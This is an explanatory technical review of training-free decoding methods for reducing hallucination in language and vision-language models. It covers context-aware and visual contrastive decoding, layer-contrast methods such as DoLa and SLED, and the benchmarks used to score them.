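# Reducing hallucination during decoding without retraining: when an output counts as grounded, when to intervene, and how strongly

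## How a fixed model writes, and what it means for its output to be grounded

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. To generate text, software repeatedly picks one piece, appends it and runs the network again. A vision-language model works the same way, with an image placed before the text. Both kinds of model sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that have no support, such as a summary that adds a cause missing from its source article, or a caption that mentions a bench when the photograph shows none.

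Further training can reduce hallucination by changing the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene during decoding, the stage at which probabilities become text. These methods require far fewer resources to set up than a training run, and anyone who can run the model can switch them on or off. But they can use only the signals that the unchanged network already produces, none of which directly measures truth.

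### One decoding step

The network handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum. If h is the vector at one position, layer ℓ updates it by addition:

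h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector h is the hidden state. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, and some researchers liken it to a lookup in a store of patterns fixed during training. Attention moves information between positions, which is how a passage or an image can influence the next token.

Each layer has several attention heads. From the current hidden state a head computes a query vector, and from every position up to the current one it computes a key vector and a value vector. The raw score of position j is

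score_j = (query · key_j) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The head sums the value vectors in proportion to these weights, and the result goes back into the hidden state.

Some methods treat attention to the image as a sign of grounding. They can measure it with the raw scores before the softmax or the weights after it, and the choice matters, since a weight may fall just because the text has grown longer. If four image tokens and four text tokens all have the same raw score, the image receives half of the attention weight. After the model writes twelve more tokens with that score, the image's share falls to 4/20, or 20%, although no raw score has changed. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models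 through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) uses the raw score for this reason and for ease of calculation. It treats the score as linear in the hidden state, so a formula gives the change in the state that would raise the score to a chosen level.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state at the newest position by a matrix and obtains one number per vocabulary token, the logit. A second softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

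p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Suppose a model has written "The mayor is" and can continue with only three names, whose logits are 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and raises the first name's probability to 0.88.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here the first name. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after excluding the less probable ones. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, their survey of decoding methods, that greedy decoding can miss a very probable continuation that follows a less probable first word.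 A correction still has to beat greedy decoding, because random sampling can itself add errors. When Jana and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, without correction, 47.8% of its captions contained an invented object under greedy decoding and 56.6% under nucleus sampling. A method that improves only on sampling may therefore do no better than uncorrected greedy decoding.

### Where a correction can enter

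*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and sorts the methods by what they change: the input evidence, the hidden states, the token probabilities, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision whether to answer. A search engine that adds a better passage to the prompt changes the input evidence before decoding starts. During decoding, a method can add a vector to the hidden state (activation steering), alter the attention scores, or change the logits, for instance by comparing predictions with and without the evidence. It can also go back and choose another continuation, or decline to answer.

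In the mayor example, adding 1.5 to the second name's logit raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.60, so greedy decoding picks that name instead. The edit changes the logits at only one step and affects later steps only through the token selected there.

An edit to the hidden state can affect later steps. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change from step to step, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and computes new ones only for the newest token. If a method edits the hidden state before the layer computes its keys and values, the edited versions enter the cache and every later step attends to them. This is why Jana and colleagues make their edit there. Editing only the query would leave that layer's cached keys and values for the token unchanged.

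The position of an edit also matters. The model predicts the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and Huang distinguishes an edit there from edits repeated at each new token. For a one-word answer, only the last prompt position matters.

Steering requires access to the model's internals, or at least to its logits. Someone who can only exchange text with a commercial model can still search, revise or abstain.

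### Faithfulness, factuality and the possible kinds of evidence

Suppose a user asks who is mayor of a town today and supplies a 2019 article that names Rivera, but Chen won the office in 2023. The answer "Rivera" is faithful because it agrees with the article, but it is not factual because it is out of date. "Chen" is factual but not faithful, because nothing in the article supports it. Huang's review opens with a similar case and adds that the appropriate answer changes if the user asks who holds the office according to the document. A careful reply to the original question would be that Rivera was mayor in 2019 and that the article does not establish who is mayor now. This reply is both faithful and factual, but it leaves the user's question unanswered.

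*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of error, though it also finds that researchers still use several overlapping sets of terms. The distinction matters when testing decoding methods, because a correction that makes the model follow its source more closely raises the probability of "Rivera" whether or not the article is current. This improves both faithfulness and factuality on a test with a current article, but improves faithfulness and reduces factuality when the article is stale.

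A decoding method may have a passage, an image or only the model's memory to draw on. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of factuality tests, scores models separately on a supplied document, an image, the model's own parameters and a search tool, but search results become a passage once they are in the prompt. If there is a passage or an image, the method can hide or blur it and measure how the prediction shifts. If there is only the model's memory, the output has no supplied source to be faithful to, so only factuality remains, and the signals come from the same network whose facts are in doubt. Huang notes that disagreement between repeated samples can expose uncertainty, but agreement isn't independent evidence that the answer is correct. A model that absorbed a misconception thoroughly in training will repeat it confidently and consistently.

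### What "training-free" covers

Authors apply the label "training-free" to quite different amounts of preparation. Huang grades them on a four-level scale:

| Level | Preparation |
|---|---|
| T0 | The method uses existing parts of the model directly |
| T1 | The method estimates statistics, a threshold or a set of directions from sample data, without fitting a predictor of its own |
| T2 | The method fits an auxiliary model, such as a probe or a controller |
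| T3 | The method changes the weights of the language model itself |

T0 and T1 leave the weights unchanged and fit no extra network, which is a reasonable boundary for the term. The preparation at T1 is called calibration. Of the 44 core studies in Huang's review, 32 are T0 and 12 are T1.

A probe, the typical T2 component, is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the hidden state. Inference-time intervention (ITI), an influential steering method, uses trained probes to select attention heads, so it is not training-free in this sense. It is still a necessary comparison because, like many T1 methods, it adds a vector at run time.

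The papers' labels need to be read with care. DoLa, which contrasts a model's last layer with an earlier one, looks like T0, but Huang codes it T1 because its developers chose the range of candidate layers on validation data. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as calibration-based rather than trained, and each calibration run uses 100 images and 500 questions, plus held-out captions. Jana and colleagues write that their method needs no calibration dataset, but they selected its settings on questions from a hallucination benchmark, which counts as calibration on Huang's scale. Anyone who uses such a method on a new model has to repeat the calibration.

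### Criterion, timing and strength

Jana and colleagues find three gaps in earlier training-free methods for vision-language models. Most do not define how much grounding is enough, they intervene at every step, and they apply a correction of fixed size. The questions these gaps raise also apply to text models.

The criterion defines what counts as enough grounding. A method needs a grounding score G that it can compute during decoding and that is meant to track how far the current step depends on the evidence. G could be the raw attention to the image, or the drop in a token's probability when the passage is removed. Either score can be wrong about a particular token, so a method with a precise criterion may still measure the wrong quantity.

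Timing means when to intervene. In the sentence "The mayor of the town is Rivera", only the name depends on the article. The words before it are mostly grammar, so a correction there can do harm but cannot help. A gate is the rule for deciding at each step whether to apply the correction. Usually it opens to apply the correction when G is below a threshold τ. If a method computes a risk score instead, the gate opens when the score is above τ. The firing rate is the share of steps at which the gate is open, which is 100% for an always-on method.

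The remaining decision is how strongly to intervene. If the two leading names have logits of 3.0 and 2.0, adding 0.5 to the second doesn't change which one greedy decoding picks, but adding 1.5 does. Adding 10 would also change the pick, but it would do so at almost any other step too, including those where the first name was right. Some methods fix the strength in advance, and others compute it at each step, for example from the distance between G and τ.

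A new method can differ from earlier ones on just one of these questions. Alvi and colleagues vary only the threshold and hold the steering vector and its size constant, so they can attribute a difference in results to timing. Many papers change two or three things at once, which makes the source of a gain much harder to find.

### How experiments score hallucination

For short answers the usual measure is exact match. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, defined it as the percentage of predictions that equal one of the reference answers once punctuation and articles are gone. *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses essentially this rule, along with a softer companion, token F1:

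P = shared tokens / predicted tokens, R = shared tokens / reference tokens, F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the model predicts "movement of the monsoon trough". Ignoring the article, the prediction has four tokens, two of which are in the reference, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Exact match is zero. Because of differences like this one, human annotators reached only 77.0% exact match on SQuAD.

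According to *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), string matching often rejects answers that people accept and rarely accepts answers that people reject. For example, it rejects "September 8, 2010" when the reference is "8 September 2010". *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) likewise found that exact match and F1 understate performance compared with using a language model as the judge. A decoding method that makes answers shorter, or closer to the passage's wording, can therefore raise exact match without making more answers correct. The meaning of the score also depends on the reference. If the reference is whatever the passage contains, exact match tests faithfulness to the passage, even where the passage is false.

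*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests factuality without supplying a source. It contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. A model that replies "No comment" to everything is perfectly truthful by this definition, so the share of answers that are both true and informative matters more. In the original experiments, 58% of the best model's answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. The human participant's figures were 94% and 87%.

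Scoring also adds noise. Lin and colleagues relied on human judges, and they also fine-tuned a model to judge truth automatically, which agreed with people in 90–96% of cases. Two outside checks suggested disagreement with 6–7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that the checkers made some of the mistakes. A multiple-choice version adds up the probability that the model gives to the true reference answers and divides it by the total for all the reference answers, true and false. The model writes nothing in that version, so a gain there may not carry over to free text.

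*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a set of yes/no questions about images, such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions ask about objects that are in the image. The rest ask about absent objects, which are either random, popular, or "adversarial", meaning that they often appear with the objects in the image. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that receive a "yes").

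On POPE, a model that answers "yes" to everything scores 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7, so F1 can be misleading without the rate of "yes" answers. LLaVA, an early vision-language model, answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and scored an F1 of 67.0. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-annotated the images and found that 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% ambiguous among the "yes" questions, against 1.7% and 4.3% among the "no" questions. The two halves are equal in size, so about 5.5% of all labels are wrong. With corrected labels, the model with the best average F1 fell to tenth of seventeen, so gains of two or three points on POPE deserve some suspicion. POPE is also of little use for measuring errors that build up over a long text, because the first token usually settles the answer.

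CHAIR covers that case by scoring captions that the model writes freely. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

In one example, a model's caption said that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects is invented, so the caption's CHAIR_i is 0.33 and its CHAIR_s is 1. The software matches words and their synonyms against 80 object categories and ignores everything else, including colours, counts, and who is doing what to whom.

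CHAIR also does not penalise omissions, so it favours short captions. If each mention had an independent 10% chance of being false, a caption with three objects would contain an error 27% of the time and one with ten objects 65% of the time. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image" raised LLaVA's CHAIR_s from 32.7 to 62.7, as its average caption grew from 64 to 91 words.

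The usual safeguard is recall, which *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) defines as the share of annotated objects that a caption mentions. (POPE's recall is a different quantity, computed over yes/no answers.) If an image has six annotated objects and a caption names four of them plus an invented one, CHAIR_i is 20% and recall is 67%. Cutting the caption to two real objects lowers CHAIR_i to zero, but it also lowers recall to 33%. Jana and colleagues therefore hold that a fair comparison must keep recall near the baseline.

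Even then, scores from different papers are not directly comparable. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with no correction, Alvi and colleagues report a CHAIR_s of 53.0, about five points above Jana and colleagues' score with greedy decoding, so a method's CHAIR score is informative only when compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

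## Comparing predictions with and without the evidence

One way to find out whether a model is using a passage is to take the passage away. At each step the software runs the network twice on the same partly written answer, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. The first run gives the context distribution, p_ctx. The second gives the prior distribution, p_pri, which reflects the model's memory and the words already on the page. By this criterion a token v counts as grounded if its probability rises when the passage is present, and the grounding score is the logarithm of the ratio:

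G(v) = log [p_ctx(v) / p_pri(v)]

A score of zero means the passage doesn't change the token's probability, and a negative score means it makes the token less likely. Contrastive decoding methods use such a difference to help choose each token.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which multiplies each token's probability by its ratio, raised to a power:

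p_CAD(v) ∝ p_ctx(v) · (p_ctx(v) / p_pri(v))^α

The sign ∝ means that the software must divide the products by their total so that they add up to one. The exponent α is the contrast strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In logarithms, the rule adds α · G(v) to log p_ctx(v), so the software can apply a softmax directly to the combined logits (1 + α) · z_ctx − α · z_pri.

In information theory, G(v) is called the pointwise mutual information between the token v and the passage c. It measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. It equals log [p(v, c) / (p(v) · p(c))], where every probability is conditional on the question and the text so far. Since p(v, c) = p(v | c) · p(c), the fraction reduces to p(v | c) / p(v), which is the ratio in CAD. If a passage has no bearing on the next token, the predictions with and without it should be identical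 and CAD should change nothing.

Suppose that a user asks who is mayor and supplies a recent article that names Chen, but the model learned in training that the mayor is Rivera. At α = 1 the calculation runs as follows:

| | Rivera (old answer) | Chen (new answer) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage, p_pri | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| With the passage, p_ctx | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
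| Ratio p_ctx / p_pri | 0.71 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| p_ctx × ratio | 0.357 | 1.013 | 0.025 |
| After division by the total | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

Ordinary greedy decoding picks Rivera, even with the article in the prompt. CAD picks Chen, with a probability of about 73% at α = 1 and 60% at α = 0.5.

The arithmetic is the same if the article is mistaken and Rivera still holds the office. Ordinary decoding then gives the correct name, with a probability of 50%, and CAD replaces it with the wrong one, with a probability of 73%.

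Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models of up to 30 billion parameters, all now several generations old. They fixed α in advance, at 0.5 for summaries and at 1 for tasks in which the prompt contradicts the model's memory. One of those tasks, NQ-Swap, replaces the true answer in each question's passage with another name, so a faithful model should give the replacement. On LLaMA-30B, CAD raised exact match on NQ-Swap from 9.6% to 37.7%. With unaltered passages, it raised exact match on the same kind of question from 23.8% to 34.0%. For news summaries from the same model, an automatic score of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

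The summary result is harder to interpret, because its baseline was nucleus sampling. Contrast can make sampling less random as well as more faithful. If the prior distribution were flat, for example, CAD at α = 0.5 would have the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67. The question-answering experiments used greedy decoding for both CAD and the baseline, so reduced randomness can't explain those gains.

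CAD raised the score of FLAN-T5 XXL, an instruction-tuned model, from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap but lowered it from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered passages. Shi and colleagues attributed the loss to those questions being in the model's training data, but more recent evidence suggests that the problem is wider. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, ran CAD at α = 1 on six newer instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Compared with sampling, it gained 7.8 points where the passage contradicted the truth and lost 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that sampling had answered correctly. A model that already uses its passage well has less to gain from a fixed adjustment towards it, which is one reason later methods vary α from step to step.

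A typical prompt tells the model to answer using the passage. That instruction makes no sense without the passage, so CAD's reference run leaves out both. Lee and colleagues also measured the two effects separately, by replacing either the passage with one from another example or the instruction with its opposite ("ignore the passage"). In the median model, changing the passage lowered the log-probability of the answer's tokens 22 times as much as changing the instruction did, and accounted for 85% of the drop caused by CAD's own reference run. CAD therefore mostly measures the effect of the passage.

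The instruction was still useful because it matters mainly when the passage and the model's memory disagree. When they agreed, the instruction's median effect was 59% smaller, while the passage's was 31% smaller. Lee and colleagues therefore contrast the full prompt with both altered versions, using a strength of 1.0 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage. This gained 7.2 points on the counterfactual passages and 0.8 on the ordinary ones, and it broke 3.7% of correct answers, about half CAD's rate. The method requires a third run of the network at every step.

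### Keeping implausible tokens out

CAD can pick a token that is unlikely even with the passage, because the ratio of two small probabilities can be large. Suppose one of the remaining tokens in the mayor example has a probability of 0.002 with the passage and 0.000001 without it. Its unnormalised CAD score at α = 1 is 0.002² / 0.000001 = 4, well above Chen's 1.01 and Rivera's 0.36, so CAD would pick this token.

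The usual remedy comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which contrasted a large model with a small one to produce livelier prose. In one example, the large model gave the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Although both probabilities were tiny, their ratio was the highest in the vocabulary. The opposite failure occurs with easy tokens. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the ratio was close to 1 and the correct ending scored below bad continuations.

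Their plausibility constraint handles both cases. It keeps a token only if

p_ctx(v) ≥ β · max_u p_ctx(u)

and removes every other token before the contrast applies. Li and colleagues set β to 0.1. In the mayor example the top token has a probability of 0.50, so the cut-off is 0.05 and the stray token at 0.002 disappears, while Rivera and Chen stay in. The constraint also switches the contrast off where the model is very sure. If the top token's probability exceeds 1 / (1 + β), or about 0.91, no other token can reach the cut-off, and the contrast has nothing left to reorder.

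CAD, as Shi and colleagues defined it, has no such constraint. It is still less exposed than the original large-against-small method, which ranks tokens by the ratio alone, because CAD also multiplies by p_ctx. "NetMessage" would score only about 0.0001 under CAD at α = 1. But the example with 0.002 shows that the extra factor doesn't protect against tokens that are merely unlikely. Visual contrastive decoding, the best-known version for images, uses the constraint. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that two related methods also use it, one that adds a misleading instruction and one that discards the most informative parts of the image.

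### Degrading or removing an image

Evidence in an image can be degraded instead of deleted, an option that is less natural with a passage. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the image in up to 999 small steps. Its motivating example is a photograph of a black banana. As the noise increases, the model gives less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green", the colours that bananas usually have in text. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) applies CAD's formula with the noisy image as the reference, at α = 1 and β = 0.1.

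The main VCD results, published in 2023, compare it with plain sampling. On the POPE questions about randomly chosen objects, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. The gain over greedy decoding was much smaller, from 87.1% to 88.5%, and came from missing fewer real objects. Recall rose from 76.3% to 84.6%, but precision fell from 97.3% to 91.8%. Because half of the questions concern absent objects, these figures imply that the share of absent objects the model hallucinated, by answering "yes", rose from about 2% to 7.6%.

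It is also unclear which part of the method matters, because the scores in Leng and colleagues' own ablations changed more with β than with α. On the hallucination questions of MME, another image benchmark, the total score stayed between 578 and 592 as α varied from 0.25 to 1. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves fewer tokens to sample from, increased the score from 592 to 635.

*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, by Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), removes the image altogether in the second run and lets the contrast grow with the caption. They had found that the two predictions move closer together as LLaVA writes, and that most invented objects appear late. Their method, M3ID, assumes that the model's prediction is a blend of the prior and an ideal prediction p* that never forgets the image:

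log p_ctx = γ_t · log p* + (1 − γ_t) · log p_pri, with γ_t = e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of tokens so far and λ is the rate of forgetting. Solving for log p* gives

log p* = log p_ctx + ((1 − γ_t) / γ_t) · (log p_ctx − log p_pri)

M3ID's correction is CAD with a strength of e^(λt) − 1, where t is the token's position. At λ = 0.02, the best value in the M3ID tests, the strength is 0.22 at the tenth token, 1.7 at the fiftieth and 6.4 at the hundredth. Instead of the plausibility constraint, M3ID uses a cut-off. It applies the correction only when the top token's probability is below that value, so high-probability predictions stay unchanged. A cut-off of 0.3 gave the best results.

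On an early 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, M3ID reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 17.5% to 13.8%, and the captions mentioned slightly more of the real objects (55.1% against 53.3%). A contrast of constant strength with the plausibility constraint reached 14.8%, so the growing schedule contributed about one point of the improvement. Raising λ to 0.1, which makes the strength about 147 at the fiftieth token, brought the share of captions with an invented object back up to 16.3% and reduced coverage of real objects to 45.5%. Favero and colleagues describe how a strong correction can omit the man from the caption of a picture of a man with a dog on a leash. A language model already gives a high probability to a person at the other end of a leash without the image, so the image adds little to that word's probability.

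On POPE, M3ID raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 63.8% to 77.5% and reduced its share of "yes" answers from 84% to 62%. VCD raised the share for LLaVA-1.5, which answered "yes" too rarely under greedy decoding, from about 39% to 46%. Both methods moved the share closer to the correct 50%. That change can raise accuracy even if the correction doesn't distinguish present objects from absent ones, and Bendre and colleagues found that VCD's shift was nearly unrelated to whether a "yes" was hallucinated.

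A 2026 method changes the arithmetic so that no token can run away. Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *VGS-Decoding*, work on medical images and compare a token's probability with the clean image, p, and with a noisy copy, p′:

VGS(v) = (p − p′) / (p + p′)

The visual grounding score (VGS) lies between −1 and +1. The method multiplies p by 1 + α · VGS(v), with a floor of 0.01, and renormalises. At α = 1 the product simplifies to 2p² / (p + p′), whereas the CAD formula gives p² / p′. A token whose probability collapses when the image degrades can therefore at most double its weight, so the method needs no plausibility constraint. The stray token that scored 4 under CAD would score 0.004 here. In the mayor example, with the passage in place of the image, the formula still gives Chen the highest probability, at 58% instead of 73%.

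Kolli and colleagues compared VGS-Decoding and VCD with greedy decoding, using three medical models and two sets of questions about scans. VGS-Decoding improved the overall score in all six combinations of model and question set, by between 0.1 and 9.1 points, while VCD scored below greedy decoding in five of the six. For LLaVA-Med on the 451 test questions in VQA-RAD, greedy decoding scored 53.6%, VCD 47.7% and VGS-Decoding 57.8%. These results are good evidence that a bounded correction does less damage to short, specialised answers, but weaker evidence about hallucination, because the overall score doesn't count unsupported statements. It combines the accuracy of closed answers with the share of reference words that open answers contain.

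### Why sensitivity to evidence is not proof of support

All these methods measure whether the evidence changes a token's probability. But a passage can raise a token's probability without supporting it, just by mentioning something of the right type. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, built such passages. In one case the question was when the United States normalised relations with China, and the passage mentioned a major announcement in 1978. The model correctly answered 1 January 1979 without the passage, but with it answered "1978" under both ordinary decoding and CAD.

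On their distractor questions, Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score under ordinary decoding was 60.4% without a passage and 36.2% with one. With CAD, it was 11.4%. Exact match exaggerates the harm, because when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, the scores were 40.8%, 51.3% and 32.5% in the same order. By that measure, the passages helped under ordinary decoding, but CAD still scored lowest.

CAD also did worse than ordinary decoding when the passage restated the correct answer, scoring 60.4% exact match against 77.6%. One such passage explained that Michael Gambon took over the role of Dumbledore after the first actor died. Asked who played the part next, the model answered "Michael Gambon" with ordinary decoding and "Richard Harris", the first actor, with CAD. The passage alludes to Harris, which presumably raised the probability of his name from a low base. The ratio is large after a rise of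 that kind, so CAD favors the name regardless of what the passage says about the person.

Better reading can't correct an error in the source, as in the mayor example. Huang therefore recommends testing a method separately on correct passages, misleading passages, and passages that don't contain the answer.

The criterion can also miss supported tokens, because some show no sensitivity to the evidence. If the model's memory agrees with the passage, both runs predict the same answer and G is close to zero. G is also close to zero when grammar or the start of a word makes the next token predictable. Favero and colleagues give the example of "peanut butter", which the model can complete without the image once it has written "Peanut bu". The comparison can miss errors too, because both runs share the text written so far. Once a caption has mentioned a kitchen that isn't in the image, words associated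 with kitchens become likely in both runs.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured how well the score identifies invented objects. They replaced the image features with zeros in the second run, computed G for each token in captions of 50 images, and compared the results with CHAIR's labels. Of the tokens in the lowest-scoring tenth, 1.6% were hallucinated, compared with 0.4% in the second-highest tenth. The score therefore carries some information, but its AUROC was only 0.588, meaning that a randomly chosen hallucinated token scored lower than a randomly chosen other token about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

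Zhao and colleagues present this as better than entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next tokens and scored 0.380. But an AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Hallucinated tokens in these captions tended to have low entropy, so reversing the ranking would give 0.620. On this small sample, low entropy identified hallucinated tokens slightly better than dependence on the image did, and computing entropy takes only one run of the network.

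## Using the model's own layers when there is no source to check

If a user asks for the capital of Washington State and supplies no passage, context-aware decoding has nothing to remove from the prompt. A contrastive method still needs a weaker prediction to compare against, which has to come from a network. Some methods take it from an earlier layer of the same model, assuming that layer reflects less factual knowledge than the last one. Others disable part of the model or measure how steadily its hidden state develops from layer to layer. None of these methods adds information, so at best they bring out a fact that the weights already hold but ordinary decoding fails to select.

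### DoLa, step by step

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, decoding by contrasting layers. The method applies the output matrix and softmax to the hidden states of earlier layers as well as the last, which gives a next-token prediction at each depth. This works without extra training because the hidden state changes gradually from layer to layer.

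In the paper's motivating example, "Seattle" has a high probability at every depth, presumably because it is a plausible city name, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the higher layers. DoLa therefore looks for an earlier layer whose prediction is still very different from the last one. It measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_v P(v) · log [P(v) / M(v)] + ½ Σ_v Q(v) · log [Q(v) / M(v)], with M = (P + Q) / 2

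M is the average of the two distributions, and each sum measures how far one of them lies from that average. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, if they share no tokens. At each step DoLa computes it between the last layer and every candidate layer, and takes the candidate with the largest value. It then scores each token by

G(v) = log p_last(v) − log p_early(v)

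and applies the plausibility constraint with β = 0.1. With invented numbers for three cities and two candidate layers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Seattle | Olympia | Spokane | JSD from last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.111 |
| Layer 24 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Last layer | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | |
| Last layer / layer 16 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | |
| After division by the total | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.04 | |

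Ordinary greedy decoding picks Seattle, while DoLa picks Olympia. Unlike CAD, DoLa ranks the surviving tokens by the ratio alone. If layer 16 had given Spokane 0.01 instead of 0.40, its ratio would have been 8 and DoLa would have picked Spokane, even though it has the lowest last-layer probability of the three.

The case for choosing a layer at every step is that predictions of names tend to keep changing until later layers than predictions of other words. Chuang and colleagues fed LLaMA-7B news text and recorded which layer differed most from the last. When the next token belonged to a name, that layer was among layers 20 to 30 in 59% of cases, compared with 22% for other tokens. For most other tokens, it was the word-embedding layer at the bottom, which means the prediction had largely settled by the middle of the network.

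Chuang and colleagues used validation data to choose the range of candidate layers, which also depends on the task. The best range was near the top for TruthfulQA and near the bottom for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and FACTOR (picking the true continuation of a passage from four options). A single fixed layer, also chosen on validation data, often did slightly better than DoLa on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. It was less reliable on GSM8K, where the best layer was the tenth on one sample of problems and the second on another.

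### What improved on TruthfulQA

On LLaMA-33B, a 2023 model, DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The prompt allowed the model to reply "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative. The model gave that reply to 38.1% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 8.2% with DoLa.

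With DoLa, refusals and other true but uninformative answers fell from 30.8% to 7.3% of the total. Answers that were both true and informative rose by 17.4 points and false answers by 6.1, a net gain of nearly three useful answers for every additional false one. When asked "What are the effects of red shoes?", the model declined to comment under ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it falsely answered that red shoes make it harder to hide.

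Fewer refusals can't explain all of DoLa's improvement, because LLaMA-7B refused only 2.9% of the questions to begin with and its share of true answers still rose from 30.4% to 42.1%. The multiple-choice results also improved, though part of that gain depends on the scoring. LLaMA-7B assigned 40.6% of the probability to true reference answers under ordinary decoding and 52.2% under DoLa. Chuang and colleagues reported 63.8% for DoLa, but they left out the final softmax for this test only.

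DoLa's results are weaker on newer models. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that DoLa, with the upper layers as candidates, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's joint score from 44.6% to 43.5%. DoLa also needs a large enough model. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, it reduced accuracy on FACTOR's news questions from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

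### Using the whole path through the layers

DoLa compares two layers of a model that may have thirty or more. SLED (self logits evolution decoding) uses all the earlier layers and corrects the last layer's prediction instead of replacing it. Zhang, Juan and colleagues (*SLED*, 2024) reason that training pushes the last layer's logits towards the true next token, so the change in logits from an early layer to the last should point roughly towards the truth.

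For each early layer and each leading token v, SLED compares that change with the change that would be right if v were the correct token. It measures the match by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. Adding up the results over all early layers and dividing by the total gives each token a share m(v), an estimate of what the network "knows". The update is

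new z_v = z_v + r · (m(v) − p_last(v)) / T

where r sets the size of the step. In the example of the three cities, suppose that m is 0.10 for Seattle, 0.80 for Olympia and 0.10 for Spokane. At r = 1 and T = 1, Seattle's logit falls by 0.40 and Olympia's rises by 0.38, which gives Olympia a probability of 60%. No leading token's logit can move by more than r at this temperature, so a bad estimate does limited damage.

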